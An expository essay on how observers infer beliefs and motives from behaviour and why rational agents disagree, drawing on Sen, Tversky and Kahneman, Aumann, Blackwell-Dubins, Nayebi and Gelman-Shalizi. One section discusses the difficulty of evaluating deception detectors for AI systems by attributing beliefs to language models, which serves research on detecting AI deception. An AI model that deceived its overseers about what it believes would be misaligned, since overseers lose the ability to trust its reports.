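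This matters to anyone who has to act on the worker's behalf. Suppose an assistant must decide whether the worker stays or leaves, and knows only that each action has a reward between −1 and 1. If the assistant picks one action, the other could be better by as much as 2. Tossing a coin reduces the greatest possible expected loss to 1. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that no policy can guarantee a loss below half the worst possible loss, so the assistant can do no better here than toss the coin.

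In practice, people often agree about each other's motives. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that nobody could have learned these from observation alone. Davidson's principle of charity is a similar assumption.

An observer therefore has to add something to the behaviour he sees, but it doesn't follow that his conclusion is true only for him, because the theorems are about how much behaviour reveals. The explanations in the table predict different behaviour if the worker's rewards changed but her way of choosing did not. If leaving came to have the highest reward, the rational worker would leave and the indifferent worker would stay. Nobody can run that experiment just by watching her, but a programmer could run it on an artificial agent whose reward function is separate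 and editable.

### The last apple

Economists have often tried to avoid questions about motives by asking only whether a person's choices are consistent with each other. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that this idea is "essentially confused", because we can't judge whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms.

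His best-known example, which Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote at length, is a guest at a dinner table. When the fruit basket contains one apple, she politely takes nothing. When it contains two, she takes one. Let x be taking nothing, y taking the first apple and z taking the other, and let C(S) be what she chooses from a set of options S:

C({x, y}) = {x}

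C({x, y, z}) = {y}

A standard condition on rational choice requires that if someone chooses an option from a set, she also chooses it from any subset that contains it. The guest violates this condition because she chooses y when z is available but not when z is gone. Yet her choices are not odd, because she is following the rule against taking the last apple.

In Sen's second example, a man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine. The offer of cocaine is evidence about the acquaintance's household that makes having tea there less attractive.

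In both examples the observer's vocabulary is too coarse. The guest seems to reverse her preference if he distinguishes only "apple" from "nothing", but not if he distinguishes the last apple from one of several. The observer makes the same kind of mistake as the colleague who knows only "alarm" and "no alarm", and he mistakes it for an inconsistency in the guest's preferences.

Bossert and Suzumura show how to include norms in the standard theory. They represent a norm as a list of pairs, each with a set of options and an option that the norm forbids in that set. The rule about apples forbids y in {x, y} and nothing else. A person's choices are then rational, given the norm, if some preference relation ranks whatever she chooses at least as high as every other permitted option. The guest can prefer an apple to nothing and still take nothing, because that is the only option the rule permits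 when one apple is left. Without norms, the definition reduces to the standard one.

This solution can easily excuse too much. Bossert and Suzumura place almost no restrictions on what a norm can forbid, although they don't claim that every norm is desirable. An observer could therefore invent a norm that forbids everything a person didn't choose, and any choices would count as rational. Explaining the office worker's choices by indifference has much the same problem, since it rules out no choice in advance and so fits any of them.

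The remedy is to look for independent evidence that the guest is following the rule about last apples. If she is, she will probably also leave the last pear, but take the last apple when she is alone at home. Whether she follows the rule is a fact about her, so an observer who attributes the rule to her can be wrong.

### What subjects thought "probable" meant

Psychologists who test people's reasoning have to decide which question their subjects are answering, because an answer can be wrong only relative to a particular question. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) tested whether people follow the conjunction rule, P(A and B) ≤ P(A), which holds because A is true in every case where A and B are both true.

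Subjects read about Linda, who majored in philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and took part in antinuclear demonstrations. In the version that Rapaport (2007) reproduces in *Introduction to Cognitive Science*, they then ranked eight statements by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". When Tversky and Kahneman offered only these two statements, 85% of subjects said the second was more likely. The two researchers thought people were judging how well each statement matched the description of Linda, which they called representativeness, instead of how probable it was.

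Critics replied that the subjects may have been answering a different question. Ralph Hertwig and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that in ordinary speech "probable" can mean something like "plausible", and the description does make a feminist bank teller more plausible than a bank teller about whom we know nothing else. Subjects may also have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, just as "coffee" means black coffee when a waiter offers "coffee or coffee with milk". The experimenters counted feminist bank tellers as bank tellers. If the subjects didn't, their two categories didn't overlap, and the conjunction rule wouldn't determine which was more probable.

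Researchers have tried several ways of finding out whether the mistake was real:

- Frequencies: Tversky and Kahneman themselves found far fewer violations when they presented a similar problem in terms of frequencies, as *Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001) recounts. Hertwig and Gigerenzer later used a story about 200 women who fit Linda's description. "How many of them are bank tellers?" is hard to hear as a question about plausibility, but it may also make it easier to see that feminist bank tellers are bank tellers. Better answers therefore fit either theory.
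- Incentives and discussion: Charness, Karni and Levin (2010), in *On the Conjunction Fallacy in Probability Judgment*, found significantly fewer violations when they offered mild incentives. The rate fell dramatically when subjects could consult each other, especially in groups of three. Other people can correct a misunderstanding of the question as well as an error in reasoning, so this doesn't separate the two either.
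- Bets: when researchers asked 60 people which statement they would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the conjunction, according to Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*. A bet on "bank teller" wins whenever the other bet wins, and sometimes when it loses, whatever anyone means by "probable".
- Separate groups: *Conjunction Fallacy*, an online post, describes a test about forecasts of a break in diplomatic relations, in which each group saw only one statement. People who saw only "a suspension of relations" had no reason to take it to mean a suspension without an invasion.

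Another dispute concerns the word "and", which does not always work in English as it does in logic. Tentori and Crupi (2011) question the claim that this makes the subjects' answers reasonable.

The bets and the separate groups are the best evidence of a real error, since each rules out a misreading that the original question allowed. But the first experiment alone did not justify saying that 85% of people reason badly, because it judged their answers by Tversky and Kahneman's own understanding of the question. The offer of money may also have made people think harder, so the difference between 85% and 56% does not measure how many people misunderstood the question.

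### Valuing one act under two descriptions

Linda's case concerns what people believe, but descriptions also affect what they prefer. Decision theorists usually consider it irrational to value an option differently under two descriptions, since changing the description doesn't change what will happen. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez defends some of these framing effects in his 2020 book *Frame It Again*. One of his main examples is Agamemnon, the Greek king whose fleet cannot sail to Troy unless he sacrifices his daughter to the goddess Artemis.

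1. Agamemnon prefers following Artemis's will to failing his ships and his people.
2. He prefers failing his ships and his people to murdering his daughter.
3. He knows that following Artemis's will and murdering his daughter would be the same act.
4. Each description draws attention to something that really matters about the act.
5. So he can rationally have both preferences, even though no single ranking of his options includes them both.

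Sen's solution does not work for Agamemnon. Taking the last apple and taking one of two are different acts, but he is evaluating a single act under two descriptions. Neither description contains a falsehood. They differ in whether they rank his duty or his daughter as most relevant.

Critics object to the last step, arguing that if Agamemnon knows both descriptions apply to the same act, he ought to consider everything that matters about it together and reach a single judgement. Bermúdez could reply that there may be no neutral description under which Agamemnon can weigh his duty against his daughter's life. But Agamemnon still has to decide whether to sail. If he acted on whichever description he heard last, the messenger who gave it would be deciding whether his daughter lived, and Agamemnon would presumably not want that. Bermúdez's argument is therefore more convincing as a defence of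 being torn than as a defence of choosing according to one description. It also gives an observer a reason to consider an act under more than one description before calling the agent irrational.

### Attributing beliefs to AI systems

Observers have much less common experience to rely on when they judge AI systems than when they judge people. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss this problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* because nobody can say that a system is lying without saying what it believes. They adopt Dennett's view that a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. Unlike some philosophers, Dennett doesn't require an internal structure that represents what the agent believes.

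Beliefs, desires and actions form a triangle, and someone who knows two of them can often infer the third. We can guess what an animal believes from what it does because we know roughly what it wants, such as food, safety and a mate. Smith and colleagues give three reasons why this is harder with a language model:

- Its goals, if it has any, are unclear, so the observer may know only one corner of the triangle.
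- Its apparent beliefs change easily with the context, and it often treats the description of a situation as an instruction to play a role.
- In a conversation, everything it does consists of saying things. A person who says one thing and does another gives away what she believes, but a model that says two contradictory things doesn't show which one it believes.

Some have suggested that models that act, for example by writing and running software, may provide better evidence. Actions help, but Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to them, because an observer can keep almost any theory of what an agent believes by changing his theory of what it wants. For instance, Anthropic revised its account of what its models had believed in the 2026 case where AI agents mistook the real internet for a simulation.

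Smith and colleagues also think that some questions about belief have no answer. If a man at his office says he left his keycard at home, there may be no fact about whether he believes it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or on some flat surface. This indeterminacy is limited, however. If he goes home to look for the card, he almost certainly doesn't believe it is in his hand.

An AI system may also have evidence that only part of it can use. Agolli (2026), in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, considers an agent that believes something while also believing that its evidence doesn't justify that belief, which philosophers call epistemic akrasia. In his main example, the agent correctly concludes from sound reasoning that a piece of software has a security flaw. A reliable evaluator warns that investigations like this one are usually defective, without pointing to any error. The part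 of the agent that assesses its reasoning accepts the warning, but the agent still believes the flaw exists.

Agolli argues that giving up a conclusion after such a warning can be a mistake, using an invented set of 1,000 warnings. The reasoning was bad in 900 cases and sound in 100. Keeping a soundly reasoned conclusion scores +1, keeping a badly reasoned one scores −1, and dropping a conclusion scores 0. Suppose the agent has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the sound cases and 45 of the bad ones, but its self-assessment has no access to the signal.

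- If the agent drops every conclusion, it scores 0.
- If it keeps every conclusion, it scores 100 − 900 = −800.
- If it keeps a conclusion only when the signal is present, it scores 95 − 45 = 50.

Agolli then gives the self-assessment separate information, which makes it right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. In 101 cases it rejects a conclusion that the signal would lead the agent to keep, and in 57 of those the reasoning was sound. If the self-assessment could overrule the agent, the score would fall from 50 to 37. So a judge that is right 92% of the time can still be wrong in most of the cases where it disagrees with the agent, and this could also be true of an outside observer. The disputed conclusions are still worth checking, since 44 of the 101 came from bad reasoning.

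The example shows why it can be hard to judge a belief unsupported, because the observer has to decide what counts as the agent's evidence. If the signal counts, the evidence may support the conclusion, in which case the self-assessment is mistaken. If it doesn't, the agent has a reliable way of choosing which conclusions to keep but may lack a justification for them. Agolli thinks there is reason to count a signal that represents whether particular steps of the reasoning succeeded. This choice resembles Abel and colleagues' question about boundaries, except that the boundary here is inside the agent.

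An observer also needs grounds for saying that the agent has two beliefs rather than merely giving different answers to different prompts. Agolli proposes looking at what each belief does. A belief in the security flaw should serve as a premise in further reasoning and guide the agent's actions, while the belief that the conclusion is unjustified should affect how the agent reports it and whether it asks for verification. Researchers could then change each belief separately. Altering the signal should change which conclusions the agent keeps without changing its self-assessment. Altering the evaluator's track record should change the self-assessment, but if the signal is strong, the agent should keep the same conclusions.

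There is some evidence that language models' internal states contain information missing from their answers. In one experiment that Agolli cites, a classifier that read a model's internal states scored 0.85 at separating the model's correct answers from its incorrect ones, where 0.5 is chance. Asking the model whether its answer was true scored 0.74. But the experiment measured whether answers were correct, and a correct answer can come from bad reasoning. Agolli says that no study has yet measured a signal of sound reasoning, and that the existing findings do not establish that any current system is akratic in the way he describes.

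## When agents with different frames disagree

Each party to a disagreement judges the other and can treat the other's opinion as evidence. If the fire officer learns that a sensible office worker believes there is only a drill, she has some reason to wonder what the worker knows. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two people who take each other's opinions into account cannot go on disagreeing.

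### Aumann's theorem

Aumann (1976), in *Agreeing to Disagree*, models two people who consider the same set Ω of possible states. The theorem has three conditions:

- Common prior: before they learn anything private, both assign the same probability to every state.
- Known partitions: each person's evidence divides Ω into cells and tells her only which cell contains the actual state. Both people know both divisions.
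- Common knowledge of the posteriors: each knows the probability that the other now gives to an event E, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end.

If all three hold, the two probabilities are equal. The proof is short.

1. Let P be the smallest set of states that contains the actual one and that no cell of either person crosses. A fact is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout P.
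2. If it is common knowledge that the first person's probability for E is q, then E has probability q within each of her cells in P.
3. Those cells together make up P, so E has probability q within P as a whole.
4. By the same reasoning, if the second person's probability is r, then E has probability r within P.
5. They share one prior, which gives E only one probability within P, so q = r.

A partition in this model records what a person can tell from her evidence. It does not record her vocabulary, meaning what she can think about, since both of Aumann's people can think about every state.

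### An exchange between two people

Suppose a building has four floors, with kitchens only on floors 1 and 4. A fire is equally likely to start on any floor, and one has started on floor 1. A and B want to know whether it is on a kitchen floor, {1, 4}. A reads a panel that shows whether the fire is on the lower two floors or the upper two, so her cells are {1, 2} and {3, 4}. B can see only the top floor from across the street, so his cells are {1, 2, 3} and {4}.

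A's probability is 1/2 and B's is 1/3. Each can work out the other's number before anyone speaks. A knows that the fire is on floor 1 or 2, so she knows that B has seen nothing on the top floor. B knows that A's probability must be 1/2, because each of A's cells contains one kitchen floor and one other floor.

A and B know each other's probabilities and still differ. Aumann used this example, with Greek letters for the floors, to show that the theorem needs common knowledge. As far as B can tell, the fire might be on floor 3. If it were, A would know only that it was on floor 3 or 4, and could not tell whether B's probability was 1/3 or 1. So B doesn't know that A knows B's probability. If they announce their probabilities in turn, they come to agree.

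| Announcement | What it reveals | Floors left for a listener |
|---|---|---|
| A: 1/2 | Nothing, because she would say 1/2 wherever the fire was. | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| B: 1/3 | The fire is not on floor 4, or he would say 1. | 1, 2, 3 |
| A: 1/2 | The fire is not on floor 3, or she would now know that and say 0. | 1, 2 |
| B: 1/2 | Nothing new. | 1, 2 |

B changes his mind because A didn't change hers.

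They would have had the same conversation if the fire had been on floor 2, which has no kitchen, so their agreement doesn't show whether the event occurred. People can also agree without using all the evidence they have between them. Suppose B could instead tell odd floors from even ones. Both would then give the event a probability of 1/2 whichever floor the fire was on, and their agreement would be common knowledge at once. Yet A would know that the fire was on floor 1 or 2, and B would know that it was on floor 1 or 3, so their combined evidence would place it on floor 1.

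Exchanging probabilities also works less well when people don't know how much evidence each probability is based on. Aumann imagines two people who start with a uniform prior over a coin's bias and toss it in private. One toss that lands heads gives a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, but so do four tosses with three heads. If one person has seen a single head and the other has seen one head and three tails, their probabilities are 2/3 and 1/3, and the pooled evidence gives 3/7. Someone who assumed that each had tossed once would get 1/2. In Aumann's model they would also have a common prior over the number of tosses, and further announcements would eventually lead them to the same probability.

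### When one agent lacks the vocabulary

B couldn't see whether the fire was on floor 1 or floor 2, but he could think about the difference, so he had a probability that it was on a kitchen floor. Now suppose his vocabulary contains only "top floor" and "lower down". The kitchen-floor event, {1, 4}, includes only part of the "lower down" cell, so he cannot express it and has no probability to announce.

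A cannot work out a probability for floor 1 on B's behalf either. Once B has seen that the top floor is clear, he is certain that the fire is lower down. His certainty is compatible with any probability from 0 to 1 for floor 1, because he has never divided "lower down" into separate floors. A and B can still compare their probabilities for "the fire is on the top floor", since both can express that event. If A teaches B about the kitchens, B will have to choose a probability for the new event, because his old probabilities do not determine it.

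The economists Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper built a model for agents like B. They replaced the single set Ω with several sets of states, some more detailed than others, and added rules that match each detailed state to a coarser one. An agent who is unaware of a possibility reasons within a coarser set and doesn't notice that anything is missing.

They found that a common prior no longer rules out every speculative trade. Suppose a firm is worth 100 as it stands. Its owner knows about a lawsuit that has an even chance of costing the firm 20, but has never thought of an invention that has an even chance of adding 20. A buyer has thought of the invention but not the lawsuit. The owner values the firm at 90 and the buyer values it at 110, so both are glad to trade at 100.

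A version of Aumann's theorem still holds in their model, though. The two traders cannot have common certainty that both strictly prefer the trade, meaning that both are certain of it, both are certain that both are certain, and so on. The owner can imagine a buyer who has never heard of the lawsuit. Such a buyer would value the firm at 100 and be indifferent to buying it at that price. The owner cannot represent the actual buyer's reason for being keen. If the buyer offered 105, the owner should suspect that he had overlooked something, although he could not say what.

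### Does rationality require a common prior?

People who share every concept can still start from different probabilities. Suppose B can think about all four floors but first divides the possibilities into "top floor" and "lower down", gives each a probability of 1/2, and then splits the second 1/2 evenly among the lower floors. His prior is 1/2 for floor 4 and 1/6 for each of the others, while A's is 1/4 for each. If they tell each other these priors before either looks, neither will learn anything. Each of them gave equal probability to the possibilities they listed first. So the vocabulary in which someone first describes a situation can influence her prior even if she later learns a finer vocabulary.

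Aumann attributes to John Harsanyi the doctrine that differences in people's probabilities should come only from differences in their information. Aumann also acknowledges that his theorem might be evidence against this doctrine, since people who respect each other's opinions often disagree. He answers that they may suspect each other of systematic errors. Amos Tversky suggested to him that people may also disregard information they find unpleasant.

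Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let each person have her own utilities but not her own probabilities, when L. J. Savage's theory of choice derives both separately for each person. Morris also uses Aumann's theorem to argue against assuming common priors. If people had common priors, they could never publicly disagree. People who seem rational do so all the time, so an economist who assumes common priors will fail to explain this important behavior.

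In *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, Lederman considers the same argument as a threat to the view that any body of evidence supports only one fully rational attitude to a claim. On that view, two rational scientists with the same evidence would have to agree. But scientists who have read each other's work for decades still disagree, as do jurors after a long and sincere debate, and we don't usually call them irrational.

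Lederman replies that the theorem depends on more than its usual statement mentions. It must also be common knowledge

- which prior the two people share
- that each updates it by the rules of probability
- that anyone who knows something knows that she knows it
- that neither has updated on a falsehood.

Lederman shows that weakening any one of these assumptions allows people with the same prior to disagree openly. For example, two jurors might have the same prior without either being sure of it, and each could then attribute their disagreement to the other's prior. The view that rational people share a prior gives no reason to think they know which prior it is.

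So public disagreement doesn't refute the common prior, but that doesn't support it either. Hanson (2006) argues for it by asking where priors come from. Suppose the office worker thinks false alarms are common because she grew up beside a fire station with a faulty siren, while a colleague who grew up elsewhere thinks they are rare. If she believes that where people grow up is unrelated to how often this office's alarms are false, she has no reason to trust her prior over his. To keep it, she has to think that her upbringing, unlike his, was connected with how often they are false. Hanson concludes that people who agree enough about where their priors came from must have the same priors.

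The argument depends on that agreement. Two people may disagree about where their priors came from, and Hanson's condition then gives them no common starting point for settling the matter. Others doubt Aumann's own case for the assumption. Hédoin (2016), in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, regards that case as purely formal. A common prior seems a reasonable requirement for people who can trace their differences to accidents they both consider irrelevant, but nobody has shown that everyone must share one to be rational.

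### Whether shared evidence brings opinions together

Different priors would matter less if evidence eventually outweighed them. When two people agree on how strongly each observation favours a claim, each observation multiplies their odds by the same number, so the ratio between their odds never changes. In the example of Galileo and Bellarmine, it would stay at 10,000. But after three more observations as strong as the first, Galileo's odds for a moving earth would be 100 million to 1 and Bellarmine's 10,000 to 1, so both would be practically certain. This is one reason to agree with *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* that giving up the common prior does not mean that anything can happen.

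David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general result of this kind in 1962. Let P and Q be two people's probabilities for an endless series of observations x₁, x₂, and so on. If every event with positive probability under P also has positive probability under Q, then P gives probability 1 to the following:

sup |P(E | x₁, …, xₙ) − Q(E | x₁, …, xₙ)| → 0 as n grows,

where the supremum is the largest gap over all events E in the future observations. In other words, the first person is certain that the second person's forecasts will merge with her own. For both to be certain of it, neither may rule out what the other thinks possible.

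Two people can fail this requirement even if both give positive probability to every finite series of observations. Suppose one is certain that a coin lands heads half the time and the other is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time. Each gives probability 0 to the long-run frequency the other expects, so their forecasts will differ however many tosses they watch. If each had left some probability for the other's hypothesis, their forecasts would have converged. The theorem also doesn't limit how long convergence takes, so two people who satisfy its conditions can still disagree all their lives.

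The merging concerns people's forecasts of what they will observe, and people whose forecasts match can still disagree about the cause. The two people who believed in different clouds over neighbouring towns, and whose hidden variables were not natural latents, agreed about the rain from the start. *Learning and Disagreement in an Uncertain World* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2006) uses a model of two learners with different priors to examine the claim that enough shared experience removes disagreement. Shared experience can fail to do so when people are unsure how to interpret what they see.

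Suppose an unreliable detector indicates a fault in 60% of thousands of tests on the same wiring. Either the wiring is faulty and the detector is right 60% of the time, or the wiring is sound and the detector is right 40% of the time. Two people begin with even odds on the wiring. One thinks an accuracy of 60% is nine times as likely as 40%, and ends at 9 to 1 that the wiring is faulty. The other thinks 40% is nine times as likely as 60%, and ends at 9 to 1 that the wiring is sound. They expect the same readings from further tests, and those readings won't change either person's odds.

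### The cost of agreement between people and AI systems

Even people who are certain to agree eventually may need to communicate a lot first. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, calculated how much communication a group of people and AI systems might need to agree if they began without a common prior. The bounds below are from the published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026).

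In the model, N agents consider M tasks. Each task has up to D possible states and a function that scores every state from 0 to 1. The agents have different priors and send each other messages about the scores they expect. They agree when, for each task, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε with probability greater than 1 − δ. Nayebi assumes that all the agents use the same states and scoring function for each task, and that each agent knows which states the others can tell apart.

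For ideal reasoners with unlimited computing power, the number of messages they need is at most on the order of

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

The first term is the number of messages the agents need to reach a common prior. Until they agree, at least one of them learns something new in roughly every N messages. Each of the N agents can divide D states more finely at most D − 1 times, which gives about N²D messages per task. By then, some single prior fits everything the agents believe. The second term is the number of messages they need to agree after adopting that prior, and it doesn't depend on D. Scott Aaronson had already shown in 2005 that agents who start with a common prior can reach approximate agreement in a number of messages that doesn't grow with the number of states.

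Nayebi also proves that, in the worst case, no method can use fewer than about MN² log(1/ε) bits. He adds a stronger bound for agents who first construct a common prior by a particular procedure and whose messages each shift beliefs only gradually:

MN²[Dν + log(1/ε)].

Here ν measures how far apart two priors are. A assigns 1/4 to each floor, while B assigns 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/2, so the absolute differences add up to ν = 1/2. If A and B had shared a prior, the term that contains D would disappear.

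Agents with limited computing power fare much worse. Nayebi considers two agents with a common prior, a single task and generous tolerances of ε = δ = 1/2. They estimate each other's expectations by sampling, and an outside judge should find it hard to tell their conversation from one between ideal reasoners. The upper bound on the number of operations has about 19 trillion digits. This bound is for one method, so the agents might manage with far fewer. But Nayebi also shows that a large number of samples can be unavoidable when the priors differ only over a very rare event, since an agent needs about a million samples to find a difference that shows up once in a million.

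Nayebi concludes that nobody can feasibly encode all human values in an AI system, and that people should agree on a short list. The general lower bound gives this only limited support, because it grows in proportion to the number of tasks and becomes prohibitive only with enormously many tasks or agents. A more serious limitation is that he assumes the agents all use one list of states and one way of scoring them, although they may disagree about which state is actual. A person and an AI system that divided the world differently, or wanted different things from it, would have to resolve that difference before his calculation applied to them. Two agents may also expect the same score and both be wrong.

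### Disagreements without a shared standard of proof

In *The Logic of Deep Disagreements* (1985), the philosopher Robert Fogelin argued that some disputes can't be resolved by argument. People can argue productively only against a background of shared beliefs and ways of settling questions. In a deep disagreement the background itself is in dispute, so neither side accepts what the other offers as proof. Fogelin's examples were abortion and affirmative action. Opponents in the abortion debate may agree about when a fetus's heart starts beating and when it could survive outside the womb, and still disagree about its moral status. They may also be unbiased, consistent and well informed, so pointing out errors won't help. Fogelin, who took the idea from Ludwig Wittgenstein, thought that the two sides could then resort only to persuasion rather than argument.

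Andrew Lugg replied in 1986 that discussion can create common ground as well as depend on it. People who begin without an agreed way to settle a question may work one out as they go, or find that they can investigate part of the question together. Richard Feldman argued in 2005 that a dispute has a rational resolution even if neither side persuades the other, because both may find that they should suspend judgement.

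Feldman's reply is correct about belief but less useful for action. Even if the worker and the officer both suspended judgement about the fire, the worker would still have to stay at her desk or leave. Lugg's reply is more promising, and the unreliable detector suggests how it might work. The two people could test the detector on wiring whose condition they already agree about. If it were right 60% of the time in those tests, the person who trusted it less would have a reason she accepted for trusting it more. In the same way, people who doubted a telescope could point it at a distant ship and check what they saw when the ship reached harbour.

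A sceptic could still say that a telescope that works on ships might not work on planets, and Galileo and Bellarmine could have disagreed about that too. Moral disputes are even harder to resolve, because there may be no agreed cases similar enough to the disputed one. So Fogelin may be right that no argument can resolve some disagreements. That would be a limit on shared evidence, but people who cannot prove anything to each other can still be disputing a claim that is true or false. Whether claims about the moral status of a fetus can be true or false is a question about morality, and the failure of argument doesn't settle it.

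### What persistent disagreement is evidence of

If one person says the kitchen is on fire and another, using the words in the same sense, says it isn't, one of them has said something false, however long they disagree. If the disagreement persists, that bears on whether anyone has reasoned badly.

Under Aumann's conditions, with Lederman's additions, two people's posteriors cannot differ if they are common knowledge. If two people do openly differ, at least one condition has failed. They may have different priors, one of them may have miscalculated, or they may not trust each other's reports. The disagreement alone does not show which condition failed or which person is at fault.

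An observer can sometimes narrow down the cause of a disagreement by watching how it changes. The faint smell should have moved the office worker from 50 to 1 in favour of a drill to 5 to 1. If the fire officer starts at even odds, notices the same smell, and agrees with the worker about how strong the evidence is, he or she should move to 10 to 1 in favour of a fire. The ratio between their odds should then stay at 50. If it does, the disagreement shows only that they started with different odds. If the worker remains at 50 to 1, the ratio rises to 500, and she has failed to account for evidence whose strength she accepts. The observer can discover this without knowing whether there is a fire or preferring either prior.

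If two people have watched the same alarms for years and still make different forecasts, probably one of them isn't learning, or one ruled out from the start something the other thought possible. If that possibility is the actual one, no amount of evidence could correct the mistake of the person who ruled it out. But when their forecasts agree and they differ only about a hidden cause, as with the detector and the wiring, both may have reasoned well from different starting points. The wiring is still either faulty or sound, so one of them is 90% confident of something false.

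## Testing an agent's model against its environment

The two people who disagreed about the wiring could settle the matter by opening the wall. More generally, we can test an agent's frame by letting the agent act on it and checking whether the results match the agent's expectations. The verdict might still depend on the observer's frame, because someone has to decide which expectations to check and what counts as success.

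### Failure by the agent's own standard

Suppose an agent assumes that a coin's tosses are independent and tries to learn how often the coin lands heads. It sees 100 results that strictly alternate between heads and tails. Its estimate settles at 1/2, and it grows more confident in that estimate as the results come in.

The agent's model can also be tested against the order of the results. A run is an unbroken series of identical results, so heads, heads, tails contains two runs. If the coin is fair and the tosses are independent, each of the 99 tosses after the first has an even chance of starting a new run. The expected number of runs is therefore 1 + 99/2 = 50.5, with a standard deviation of √99/2, or about 5. The agent saw 100 runs, about ten standard deviations above the expected number.

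An observer who points this out doesn't need a standard of her own, because the expected number of runs comes from the agent's model and the agent can count the actual runs itself. But someone has to think of counting runs, and the model gives no reason to do so. Under the model, every sequence of 100 results from a fair coin is equally probable, including the alternating one, and the order of the results carries no information about the coin's bias. An agent that trusted the model might therefore keep only a tally. The tally would be 50 to 50 whether the results alternated or were jumbled, so the agent could never discover its mistake. The observer's frame can therefore influence which test anybody tries, but not how many runs there are.

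Statisticians use tests of this kind routinely. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, describe a procedure called a posterior predictive check:

1. Fit the model to the data y, which gives a probability distribution over the model's possible settings θ.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many new data sets y*, each the same size as y.
3. Choose a statistic T, such as the number of runs.
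4. Estimate Pr(T(y*) ≥ T(y) | y), the probability that simulated data would have a T at least as large as the real data. A very low probability is evidence against the model.

The procedure doesn't require a rival model. Gelman and Shalizi give the example of Newtonian physics around 1900. Physicists could see from Mercury's orbit and the photoelectric effect that something was wrong with it, before anyone had relativity or quantum mechanics to replace it with. This is a difficulty for the view that a frame can be false only relative to another frame, since these physicists had no other frame to prefer.

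The two statisticians had a similar experience with a model of American elections that assumed income affected voting equally strongly in every state. Graphs showed that its predictions fit survey responses poorly, and a more flexible model showed that the voting gap between rich and poor people was much wider in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut.

They also say that every model in social science is false, and that an analyst with enough data could reject any of them. It is more useful to ask whether a model resembles its subject closely enough in the respects that matter to its users. As with comparing two false weather forecasts, the answer depends on the aim but not on who is judging.

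### Learning with a misspecified model

One might expect an agent that updates its beliefs correctly to find such mistakes without a separate check. It may not if its model is misspecified, meaning that none of the model's possible settings matches the process that produces the data. Suppose the data come from a distribution q. The distance of a setting θ from q is

d(θ) = lim (1/n) E[log q(y₁, …, yₙ) − log p(y₁, …, yₙ | θ)] as n grows.

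If d* is the smallest distance that any setting achieves, then under fairly mild conditions the agent's probability for θ after n observations is roughly proportional to

p(θ) · exp(−n(d(θ) − d*)).

Settings further from q than the best one lose probability exponentially fast, so the agent becomes confident in the best setting it considered. Gelman and Shalizi point out that this setting may still give wrong values for the quantities a scientist cares about.

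The agent may not even settle on one belief. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent believes it lands heads either 1/4 or 3/4 of the time and initially considers the two equally likely. Every head multiplies its odds on 3/4 by three, and every tail divides them by three. After 100 tosses, a lead of ten for either side is typical. If heads lead by ten, the agent's odds on 3/4 are 3¹⁰, or 59,049 to 1. If tails later lead by ten, it will be just as sure of 1/4. These swings can continue forever, and for most of that time the agent will be nearly certain of something false.

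A simple check would reveal the problem. When heads lead 55 to 45, a coin that lands heads 3/4 of the time should have given about 75 heads, with a standard deviation of 4.3. The agent misses this because its updating only compares the two settings with each other, and 55 heads fit 3/4 much better than 1/4. Adding a third hypothesis, "something else", would not easily solve this, because the agent would have to assign a probability to each result under that hypothesis.

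Even an obvious failure won't correct an agent's model unless the agent can use it as evidence. In *Where Reliability Lives*, Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden (2026) gave false testimony to software agents in a simulated mining settlement. Agents set to trust the source made about 900 futile attempts per run, even though the simulation refused each one and gave a reason. They kept trying because their decision procedure didn't take refusals into account. Because the designers had fixed what was true in the simulation, there was no doubt that the agents were wrong.

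### MacIntyre on traditions in crisis

A scientific tradition is harder to refute than a model of a coin, because its members can usually change one assumption and carry on. In *Epistemological Crises, Dramatic Narrative and the Philosophy of Science* (1977), the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre considered how they might still have to admit defeat. In his view, a tradition can fail by its own standards, and a rival is rationally superior if it can explain, as the older tradition could not, why the older tradition worked as well as it did and why it broke down where it did.

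Ptolemy's astronomy shows what this might involve. Astronomers in his tradition wanted to describe the heavens using uniform circular motion, but Ptolemy got accurate predictions only by making each planet's motion uniform as seen from a point away from the centre of its circle. Later astronomers criticised this as a breach of the rule. Kepler's theory, on which planets follow ellipses and move faster when nearer the sun, explains why Ptolemy needed the off-centre point and why it worked. Planets do speed up and slow down, and when an ellipse is nearly a circle, the off-centre point approximates their motion well.

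The coin's results have a similar explanation. If someone is turning the coin over by hand each time, there should be exactly 50 heads and 100 runs, which explains why the agent seemed to estimate the bias correctly but got the runs wrong. Likewise, if every earlier drill ended within five minutes and the alarm has now been ringing for twenty, the office worker's frame has failed by a standard she accepts. A fire would explain both why the alarm hasn't stopped and why it sounded like a drill.

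MacIntyre's test has two limits. It can show that one tradition is better than another, but both may still be wrong. It also works only if the older tradition has standards strict enough that it can fail them. A worker can keep believing for a long time that the alarm is a drill if she is prepared to suppose that the manager has lost the key to it, and then that someone has hired a smoke machine. But she has to make these further claims to keep her belief, and anyone can check whether there is a smoke machine.

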